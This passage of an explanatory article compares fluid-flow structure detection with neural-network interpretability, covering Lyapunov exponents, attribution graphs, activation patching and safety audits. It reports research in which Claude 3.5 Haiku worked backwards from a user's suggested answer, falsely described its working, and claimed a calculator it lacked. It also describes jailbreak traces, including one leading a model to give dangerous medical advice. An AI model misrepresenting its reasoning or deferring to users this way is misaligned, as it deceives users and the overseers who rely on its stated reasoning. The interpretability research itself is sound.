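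The underlying problem is that any single particle appears motionless to an observer moving with it. The relative positions of several particles provide information that no change of observer can remove. *Objective Flow Measures Based on Few Trajectories* (2022) introduces an objective measure of rotation that needs at least three particle paths in two dimensions and four in three dimensions.

*Relative Fluid Stretching and Rotation for Sparse Trajectory Observations* (2023) reports that, in the Bickley jet, a single-path measure indicates strong stretching almost everywhere outside the central jet, whereas the FTLE shows it only along thin ridges. Newer measures of relative motion matched the FTLE and LAVD maps much better than the single-path measure did.

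### Judges with methods of their own

Hadjighasem and colleagues had helped develop at least half of the methods they compared, including all three that agreed on the Great Red Spot. They also chose the settings for every method, although they say they tried to choose favourable ones. However, they reported serious failures of their own methods, including the FTLE's false positives and the three vortices that the geodesic method missed.

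Badza later compared eight methods in a thesis, adding noise to the velocities and reducing their resolution. Badza recommended three: LAVD, a clustering method called coherent structure colouring, and stochastic sensitivity, which estimates how uncertain each particle's path is. One of Badza's supervisors had devised stochastic sensitivity, so this comparison was not fully independent either.

Badza prefers the FTLE to the geodesic method for finding repelling lines, even though Haller had promoted the geodesic method partly to correct the FTLE's faults. Three versions of the geodesic algorithm produced different sets of lines, and noise could make the lines unrecognizable. Badza did not test geodesic vortex boundaries, so these results don't contradict the good results for those. Fuzzy clustering again did poorly. It switched to a completely different set of clusters and then back as Badza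 reduced the resolution of the Bickley jet data.

Badza calls most comparisons of these methods "ill-defined" because each method defines a coherent structure differently. Researchers still have not settled on a definition. *Objective detection of coherent vortices from instantaneous flow data* (2025) tests a new way to find vortices in a snapshot and acknowledges that no rigorous definition of a vortex exists for one of its test flows. It uses the FTLE as its reference for the true structures, and the new measure matches the FTLE ridges well. But those ridges can also mark shear, so researchers would still have to carry the regions forward with the flow to see whether the fluid in them stays together.

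## How far does the fluid comparison hold for a neural network?

Researchers have computed the finite-time Lyapunov exponent for small image classifiers, and its ridges fall mostly on the boundaries between classes, as a fluid dynamicist would expect. The comparison is weaker for language models, because attention lets tokens affect one another and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between two activations.

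### What plays the part of time?

The comparison usually treats layers as moments in time and the activation vector as a particle's position. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the residual stream, much as a simulation moves a particle by adding its velocity multiplied by a time step, so the update corresponds to velocity. Tracing one input through the layers therefore gives a Lagrangian description of it.

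Population statistics fit the fluid comparison less well. The earlier comparison with a current meter treats layers as places along a pipe. If layers are moments instead, the mean activation at layer 20 is more like a snapshot of a thousand particles at one instant. A strictly Eulerian measurement would fix a point in activation space and record the update there, whether or not any real input reaches that point. An auditor can do this exactly, because the network's parameters specify the whole velocity field. So the analogy fairly describes the difference between following one input and sampling many, but theorems about velocity fields don't automatically apply to means and probes.

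*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the path of one token through a language model's layers "vertical". It also describes a "horizontal" path, which stays at one layer and follows the newest token's activation as the model generates text. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats depth, generation and training as a model's three "clocks". The vertical path has between 6 and about 100 steps. The horizontal path can have thousands, and at each step the model's output becomes part of its next input. A trace of one forward pass covers only the vertical path, so it can miss how a token chosen much earlier led to the output under investigation.

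### Ridges between the classes

Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, made the most direct transfer from fluid mechanics. They used multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention, and calculated

λ(x) = (1/L) × ln Λ₁(x)

Here L is the number of hidden layers, and Λ₁ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes to the input x affect the activations in the last hidden layer. The formula is the same as the one for fluids, with depth in place of time.

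They first trained networks to classify points in a plane as inside or outside a circle. In narrow, deep networks, ridges of high exponents ran along the circle. Stretching was greatest at right angles to the ridges, as it is for repelling lines in a fluid.

They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 98.88% accuracy. Exponents were small or negative at the centre of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. The network made more errors on test images with high exponents, and an ensemble of ten networks was less certain about them. When the researchers altered a 9 in small steps towards a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary between the two digits and then fell. The researchers measured errors without using the exponent, so the link between the two is better evidence than a map of exponents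 that merely looks plausible.

Storm and colleagues also point out that the exponent can average zero over all inputs while some inputs have large positive values. For example, over 16 layers an exponent of 0.3 multiplies a small change by about 120, and an exponent of −0.3 divides it by the same factor. If half the inputs have each value, the mean is zero, but the network is extremely sensitive to small changes in half of its inputs. This is a realistic concern because the distribution of exponents settled around zero during training.

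The ridges faded as the researchers widened the layers. A wide network can spread its inputs out in a high-dimensional space and leave the output layer to separate them. To check this, the researchers left the hidden weights random and trained only the output layer. The network's error fell as the width increased, although fully trained networks still did better. So a missing ridge does not show that a network treats two inputs alike. That could matter for language models, whose layers are typically thousands of entries wide.

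Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, found another way for a ridge to disappear. They trained two quite different neural ODEs, which move an input along a continuous flow instead of through separate layers, to separate points in two interlocking crescents. In both, the ridge closely followed the decision boundary but did not match it exactly, because the exponent leaves out the final layer, which converts positions into labels.

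They then penalised large exponents during training. In the first network, a penalty over the whole flow lowered the exponents almost everywhere but hardly changed the classifications, because the final layer compensated. A penalty on only the first fifth of the flow removed the ridge near the centre of the map, yet the network still separated the classes. It also became less sensitive to small changes in its input, as intended. A ridge is therefore a useful clue to where a network's decision changes, but an auditor can't conclude from the absence of a ridge that there is no decision boundary.

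### One layer at a time, or the whole path?

Measuring layers separately can give a misleading picture of what happens along a path. Suppose one layer stretches activations fourfold along x and squeezes them to a quarter along y, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a maximum stretch of 4, but a small change passes through the pair unaltered.

Farid found a milder version of this in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The test used eight prompts of 16 tokens. Training made the average layer much more expansive. Adjusted for growth in the length of the residual stream, the mean exponent per layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in a 6-layer model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in a 12-layer model. The exponent for the whole stack rose much less, from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the 6-layer model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the 12-layer model.

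The layers were increasingly stretching in different directions. Farid measured this with the ratio

κ = ln(stretch of the whole stack) ÷ sum of ln(stretch of each layer)

which equals 1 if every layer passes its most stretched direction on to the next. It fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. An auditor who inspected each layer separately would therefore greatly overestimate how much a small change can grow on its way through the network.

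These are small models, but *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B. In two models with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, Jaca and colleagues found that small changes grew quickly in the early layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last few.

### Small changes and generated text

As a model generates text, two nearly identical runs usually separate suddenly. Jaca and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model pairs of prompts whose embeddings differed very slightly, and had it always choose the most likely next token. In roughly 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text for a while, even though their activations differed, and then diverged rapidly after the first differing token.

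They interpret this as a sign of chaos. But in textbook chaos, small differences grow exponentially, and exponential curves generally fitted their data poorly, so they also counted how many tokens the model generated before the first difference. The Lyapunov exponent isn't well suited to these jumps from one token to another, because it describes the response to an infinitely small change, and such a change can't alter which token ranks first unless two are exactly tied.

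Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided the jumps by feeding back a probability-weighted average of all the token embeddings instead of the embedding of one chosen token. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop could settle into repeating text or become chaotic. The result depended on the temperature, which controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the likeliest tokens, and on a vector that Jones added to the activations. However, the model's input was only a fixed prompt and one fed-back vector, so the experiment does not establish that ordinary text generation is chaotic.

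Ordinary generation does have one structure that is easy to recognise, the repetition loop. Farid had GPT-2 and a Pythia model continue 40 prompts, always choosing the most likely token, and 37 runs in each model ended in a loop. With random sampling the model can escape. If only one other token competes with the repeated one, the chance of escape at that step is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(Δ/T))

where Δ is the gap between their scores and T is the temperature. The smallest gap in a GPT-2 loop had a median of 0.36 in the second cycle and 2.33 in the sixth. At a temperature of 0.5, that would reduce the chance from about 33% to under 1%.

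Farid could calculate the escape probability at any temperature from a single run, because the text inside a loop is known in advance. Repeated sampling gave matching results. So one trace can sometimes support a frequency claim, although here the frequency is over random draws on one prompt. Farid still had to test many prompts to find out how many lead to loops.

Statistical models can describe how the same paths tend to move. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted models to about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps from eight language models. A single linear rule explained about 51% of the variation in the next activation vector. A model that switched between four regimes, each with its own rule, explained about 68% on held-out text. Like Taylor's K for the ocean, these models summarise many paths without explaining any one of them. Carson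 and Reisizadeh suggest that some regimes may correspond to failures, but they found the regimes by clustering the linear model's errors, so that interpretation needs a separate test.

### A prompt is many particles

Cream in a cup of tea is nearly a passive tracer: it moves with the flow without changing it. Tokens are not passive, because attention makes each token's update depend on the tokens before it. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) therefore models tokens as interacting particles and finds that they tend to cluster as they pass through the layers. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) shows that tokens can remain in several clusters for a long time before the clusters merge.

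These results are for simplified transformers. Farid measured how closely the token vectors in GPT-2 pointed in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the value rose from 0.19 to 0.80 across the layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the theory describes the untrained network better than the trained one.

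Jaca and colleagues tested the role of attention by limiting how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the paired runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, the runs stayed identical because the altered prompt fell outside the window before any generated token had changed. When the window was long enough to still include the prompt, the runs diverged after a delay.

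We can repair the analogy by treating the whole context as one particle, whose position consists of the vectors at every token. Prompts in separate runs don't affect each other, so these larger particles are passive again. But a 1,000-token prompt in a model with a residual stream of 5,000 entries then moves in a space of five million dimensions, and prompts of different lengths move in different spaces. Different prompts also can't be infinitesimally close, because text changes by whole tokens. And an auditor who traces only one token position isn't following a closed parcel, because information from earlier positions can enter at every layer.

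### How far apart are two activations?

Unlike distance in the ocean, distance in activation space is disputed. An engineer can rewrite a network so that one layer's activations h become Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and the next step begins by multiplying by A⁻¹, without changing any output. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from this that a network's behaviour determines its internal representations only up to such a transformation.

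Rewriting the activations can change the exponent completely. The earlier flow carries (x, y) to (3x, y/3). If A divides the first coordinate by 3 and multiplies the second by 3, the map from the input to the rewritten activations takes (x, y) to itself, and the exponent drops to zero. No change of observer in a fluid could do this, so objectivity in the mechanical sense gives much less protection in a neural network.

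Researchers have proposed several alternatives to ordinary distance. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) derives lengths and angles from the model's internal representations, while an earlier proposal used the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. Jaca and colleagues used several distance measures because none is standard. Under some measures, the same pair of runs separated gradually, and under others abruptly, but the overall pattern of divergence was consistent.

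Another option is to use quantities that don't depend on the choice. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the product vᵀh, where v approximates how the activation h affects the score for a given word. If h becomes Ah, v becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀv, and the product is unchanged. An exponent calculated from the input to the output scores doesn't depend on the choice either, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. The exponents for the digit classifier and the neural ODEs are calculated only up to the activations before the final layer, so they depend on how the network encodes those activations.

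### An ocean that can be run again

The most important difference favours the auditor. As Farid notes, researchers can run a trained transformer millions of times, observe every activation and calculate exact derivatives. An auditor can restore an input, change one activation and see what happens, but an oceanographer cannot put the same water back into the same eddy.

Running the same prompt twice may not produce exactly the same text, because computers round numbers, and processing a prompt alongside different requests can change the rounding. In the smallest model that Jones tested, changing only how requests were grouped altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 out of 192 periodic ones. Someone who wants to reproduce an incident should therefore record the software, hardware and batch settings as well as the prompt.

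### Which of the four requirements carry over?

None of these network studies assesses its methods against the four requirements that Hadjighasem and colleagues proposed for fluids, so applying the requirements to networks is an inference. All four seem to apply, but two need changes.

Objectivity has to be stricter for a neural network than for a fluid. A method should give the same answer after any rewriting of the activations that doesn't change the network's outputs, not only after a rotation.

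The requirement for a quantitative definition applies unchanged to neural networks. It is easy to meet for a classifier, where the label indicates which side of a boundary an input is on. It is much harder to meet for something like "deceptive reasoning", because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as deceptive.

Methods for neural networks must also succeed on realistic cases, and there is little evidence that they do. Interlocking crescents and handwritten digits are simple test cases, roughly comparable to the double gyre in fluid mechanics. The language-model experiments are closer to real use, but most of the detailed ones involve small models, few prompts or both.

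A proposed structure is easier to carry forward in a network than in a fluid, but it needs a different test. A fluid region passes if it holds together. This proves little in a network, because many networks squeeze large sets of inputs together whether or not the inputs have anything important in common. An auditor should instead run new inputs from both sides of the proposed boundary and check whether the model's outputs differ as predicted.

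## How is a single input traced, and what can one trace establish?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when a user suggested an answer to a maths problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, worked backwards from that answer while presenting its steps as an ordinary calculation. They traced how the suggestion led to a number in those steps, then altered the activations involved and saw the number change. A trace that passes such a test is good evidence of why a model gave a particular output. But the researchers gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace doesn't show how often a model behaves that way.

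### Building an attribution graph

The researchers used an attribution graph, as in the earlier explanation of the acronym "DAG". To make one, they first train a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. They train it once for each model and reuse it for every prompt.

A cross-layer transcoder consists of features, each of which belongs to one layer. A feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the substitute MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

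a(ℓ) = JumpReLU[E(ℓ) h(ℓ)]

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to bring ŷ(ℓ) close to the real MLP output. It also penalises active features, so that only a few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for their 18-layer model. On average, 88 were active on each token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active on each token and an error of 21.7%.

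An auditor could swap the transcoder in for the MLPs and run the result, called the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement picked the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was at least 80% confident. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still give a figure of about 50%. The original is easier to match on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only on prompts from the task it studies.

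The replacement model matches the original model half of the time, which isn't good enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention weights and the scaling factors from layer normalisation, and hold both fixed. Then, at every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence later features but are themselves unexplained.

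The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly on this prompt, but this proves very little because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses, so even a useless transcoder would match. The share of influence that runs through features instead of error nodes matters more, as does whether the features affect one another in the original model as they do in the graph.

With attention and scaling fixed, the direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

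A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges entering a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", while a "capital" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5. Their edges are 3 and 2, so together they contribute 5.

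Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges, scales those entering each node so that they sum to 1, and puts the results in a matrix M. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

The software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, this removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. A researcher then labels each remaining feature, mostly by reading texts that activate it, and groups similar features into "supernodes".

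### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model produced "Austin". It might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" fed features for "Texas", and features for "capital" fed a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and the capitals group both led to features that promote "Austin". In the shortcut, the "Dallas" features connected directly to the "Austin" features.

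To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the Dallas run, the model answered "Sacramento".

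The swap is the most convincing of these tests because crude damage to the model could easily spoil an answer but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state. The changes in other features are weaker evidence because the researchers held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer had to agree with the graph. They therefore gave the most weight to effects on the model's output. Setting features to negative values is a stronger change than switching them off. The tests show that the route can control the answer, but not how much of the original answer depended on it.

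*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar steps in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, with an automated method that uses the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. Switching off a group of neurons for Dallas and Texas cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, so other parts of the model must have supported it too. Switching off a group for capital cities made the model answer "Texas", at 93.4%. Finding similar steps without a transcoder makes it less likely that the two steps are an artefact of the transcoder.

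Such experiments are easy to overinterpret. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results support separate paths, but not this explanation of how the digits combine.

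Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model. The corrected replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but diverged considerably over later layers. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore needs more checking than a short one.

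### Patching one activation at a time

Activation patching, which needs no transcoder, replaces an activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes. For the Dallas prompt, an auditor could save the output of one attention head (one of several units within an attention layer) while the model processes the Oakland version, then insert it into the Dallas run. If the answer shifts towards "Sacramento", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. This is direct evidence about the original model, but the auditor has to choose a suitable second prompt, run the model again for each component they test, and work out what the head's output represents.

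In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) question how researchers reuse these measurements. Suppose patching head B raises the correct answer's score by 0.5 relative to a wrong answer's. Researchers describing the whole circuit might then assume that B still contributes 0.5 when an earlier head, A, changes. Patching one head at a time generally can't test that assumption.

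Let Y(u, v) be the score when A outputs u and B outputs v, with 0 standing for a head's original output. The test is

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect when A has not. Suppose Y(0, 0) is 1 and Y(0, v) is 1.5, but Y(u, 0) and Y(u, v) are both 0.2. Then B has an effect of 0.5 while A is intact and none once A has changed, so T is −0.5. Patching B alone gives only the first two scores. Patching A alone doesn't usually give either of the other two, because B then computes a new output from A's changed output.

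Many possibilities can go undetected. Suppose the score is a cubic polynomial in the outputs of two heads, A and B, with each output summarised by one number. If A affects B linearly, patching the heads one at a time can determine only seven combinations of the polynomial's ten coefficients, which leaves 30% of the possibilities open. With five heads, patching can determine at most 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, which leaves 71.4% open.

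Real models aren't exactly linear in this way, so single patches gave weak evidence about the interactions rather than none. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of them, the interaction they had singled out from their theory was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together.

They then measured T in a GPT-2 Small circuit that completes a sentence with the name of the recipient. In the median run, T was typically 2.62% of B's usual effect, so reusing the single-head measurement would have caused little error. Some combinations were further off, and the largest discrepancy in each run had a median of 17.4% across runs. In a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts, the size of T was within the set limits for all eight sentence templates.

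This is encouraging, but the test held B's output fixed, so it left out A's influence on what B writes. The comparison with unrelated heads was also inconclusive, and Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory. They recommend running the two missing combinations whenever a claim depends on an effect carrying over, recording the internal states that each patch produces, and using the same range of changes when comparing single and joint patches. In their data, a difference in range had made joint patching falsely look weaker in many cases.

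### Tracing where attention goes

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed ACC++ to explain why a model attended to one word and not another. Standard attribution graphs and patched heads don't explain this. ACC++ needs one forward pass of the original model, with no replacement model or second prompt.

For an attention head, let d be the position doing the attending and s a position it could attend to. If x(d) and x(s) are the residual stream vectors at those positions, the attention score is

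A′(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s), where Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The matrices W_Q and W_K produce the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores for all the positions that d can attend to into weights A(d, s), which add up to 1.

x(d) is the sum of the outputs of earlier components at d, so the score splits into one contribution from each component. ACC++ splits these further by factoring Ω into paired directions, which serve as channels between earlier components and the head. A candidate signal is one component's output along one channel. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on A(d, s), removes the highest-ranked one, recalculates A(d, s), and repeats until it falls below a threshold τ. It does the same on the source side. For example, if a head places 80% of its attention on "Dallas" and τ is 30%, ACC++ removes signals until the weight is below 30%. The removed signals form the trace,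 and the method then moves back to any attention heads that produced them.

Recalculating the weight, and not just the score, is important because a signal that raises every position's score equally has no effect on where the head attends. A method that used only A′(d, s) could include such a signal by mistake.

ACC++ graphs generally have 50% to 90% fewer edges, and sometimes fewer still, than graphs from ACC, an earlier method by two of the same researchers. For Gemma-2 2B on the task of naming a recipient, the average fell from 7,086 edges to 215. The comparison does not cover attribution graphs. The smaller graphs made it practical to compare traces between prompts, which revealed that a model can use different circuits for different wordings of the same task.

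The removal rule establishes a cause of the attention, which may not be a cause of the answer. Franco and colleagues therefore also removed some of the signals from the model, which often affected its performance. ACC++ also relies on a rule of thumb to set τ and does not trace what led an MLP to write a signal. Another language model labels the signals, and only 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test of whether the label fitted, compared with 63% in GPT-2 Small.

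Franco and colleagues also traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. In their account, an MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at the last word, "is", that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas" for geographic associations. The head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The account has no separate Texas step. But *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used transcoders on 100 questions of this type in the same model and found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them.

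The two results may not conflict, because the Texas step could happen in MLPs, whose inputs ACC++ doesn't trace. An auditor who relied on either method alone would still have an incomplete account. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, makes attribution graphs more complete by adding attention to them.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

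Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It could be a useful safety check if it reflected how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, which matched its written working. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing, but they couldn't rule out a calculation that the graph had missed.

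The third case was a longer problem in which the same cosine had to be multiplied by 5. The user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude's working gave 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, features for the suggested "4" and for the multiplication by 5 fed features that represent dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and these promoted "8" as the next digit. So the model had chosen an intermediate result that would lead to the user's answer.

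This would not have been apparent from the number alone. In radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 could be mistaken for a rounded calculation.

The researchers suppressed each group of features along the path, and activity further along it fell every time. Suppressing the features for "4", for "5" or for dividing by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8, and suppressing the later groups made an answer beginning with "8" less likely. The researchers also changed the user's suggestion, and Claude's working consistently led to the suggested answer. When they added different suggestions to the square root problem, Claude still computed the root correctly and always finished with the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

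Changing the suggestion requires no access to the model's activations, and by itself would have shown that the hint affected the answer. The trace also showed how, by identifying the backwards division. Together, the experiments support two claims about this prompt: Claude wrote 0.8 because the user had suggested 4 and the next step was to multiply by 5, and its written working misrepresented how it got the number.

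The graph does not show why Claude used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to flattery or to using hints affected where attention went, but their graph held attention fixed, so it could not show this. They also chose an artificial problem and had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would have a harder job. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens in a model's written reasoning, as part of a method for detecting mismatches between that reasoning and the model's internal computation.

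### Missing steps and selected successes

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their published examples are successes. In March 2025, they roughly estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had chosen to try. This estimate measures something different from the 50% match between the replacement model and the original, since a graph can be exact on a prompt and still give a researcher no useful insight.

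Frozen attention is one common reason a trace leaves out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

Freezing attention can also change the result of an intervention. In a trace of a jailbreak, Lindsey and colleagues switched off features that mark the start of a new sentence, where the model had begun to refuse. With attention frozen, the model mostly refused straight away, but when they let attention respond, the model carried on complying. An auditor who ran only the first experiment would have been wrong about what those features do in normal use.

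In other cases, most of the computation is in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't work out what had triggered the refusal. This is a particular problem for safety audits, because attackers often use unusual text and transcoders reconstruct unusual text poorly.

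Standard graphs also leave out inactive features, although an output can occur because a feature was inactive. For example, Claude has features that promote saying it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude invented an answer about someone with a familiar name, a researcher would need to know why those features were inactive.

The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that runs through features rather than error nodes. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports a score of 0.72 for a graph of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. The score fell to 0.57 in a version small enough for a person to read. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders, achieves about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters. This is a good result for small models, but it doesn't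 show that graphs of larger models now succeed more often.

### Automating the work

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes, but working out the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, and validation can take longer. Birardi cites about two hours for an experienced researcher. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

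Patel and colleagues had a language model label and group the features instead. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a dense one. On automated tests, the groups were at least as easy to interpret as those made by people. The software found no intermediate step in three of the capital-city questions. It had missed relevant features in two of them, and the pruned graph had none in the third. The software worked well on a simple, familiar pattern, but on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

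They also tried an open-ended search. The software annotated graphs for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, another language model picked ten for review, and the researchers judged two of those interesting. In one, the model continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the passage hadn't mentioned water. Further sampling produced the name of a river, which suggests that the model was planning ahead. The search doesn't show how common interesting mechanisms are, because nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs.

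Automated labels need testing too. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo ran 45,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and their labelled groups steered the model as predicted in all four domains. All four involved factual recall, so the result gives little evidence about labels such as "deception".

Arora and colleagues came closer to a safety audit by studying a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice to a user who has lost track of their pills. The user complains that the model's earlier advice was "ridiculous", and the researchers found a group of neurons that responds to this word. Doubling the group's activity raised the share of harmful responses from 28% to 90%, and switching the group off lowered it to 12%.

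These percentages come from 50 responses per condition to a single prompt, with another language model as the judge. The researchers who discovered the jailbreak had reported a success rate of 5.5% with a different judge. The intervention is good evidence that the neurons affect the advice, but none of the percentages estimates how often real users would receive harmful advice.

### From one trace to a safety claim

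To support a claim about an incident, an auditor should intervene on the prompt that caused it and show that the original model's output changes as the trace predicts. The auditor can then say that a particular path contributed to the output. Showing that this path was the only cause is much harder, because models often use several paths at once, as with the Dallas prompt. Unexplained error nodes and frozen attention may hide other paths.

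An existence claim needs only one validated case, so the trace doesn't have to explain the output completely. But the evidence has to come from the original model, because some features may exist only in the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders from different random starting points and compared their features. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another training run. With a million, only about 22,000 did. In the 32,000-feature transcoder, most of the features that recurred corresponded to single neurons, and in the largest one about half did. An auditor who trained a second transcoder might therefore get a graph with different features for the same prompt.

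Failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be quite likely to miss a dangerous computation, so a search that finds nothing should only slightly reduce an auditor's concern.

A single trace can't establish a rate, as the toy example of q showed, and more traces don't necessarily help. If researchers choose prompts that look interesting and publish the graphs that are readable, even a large collection won't represent ordinary use. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned the rhymes in the other poems, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, so "about half" isn't an estimate of how often Claude plans its rhymes.

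An auditor also can't safely rely on counting how often one feature from a trace is active. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Counting any one feature would therefore miss cases where the model produced the same word through other features.

To estimate how often Claude works backwards from a suggested answer, an auditor would need a representative sample of questions that contain suggestions, and a test that is practical to run on all of them. Changing the suggestion and checking whether the working changes to match would be a reasonable start. The trace could then help establish whether the cases that fail this test share the same mechanism.

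## What do population statistics of activations establish?

Population statistics can show that a property such as deception is readable from a model's activations, and how reliably, on inputs like those the researchers tested. They can also show what changed between two versions of a model. By themselves, they don't show that the model uses what they measure. A probe can score well by responding to something that accompanies deception in the test data. If deception is rare, most of even an excellent probe's alarms will be false.

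### Four ways to summarise activations

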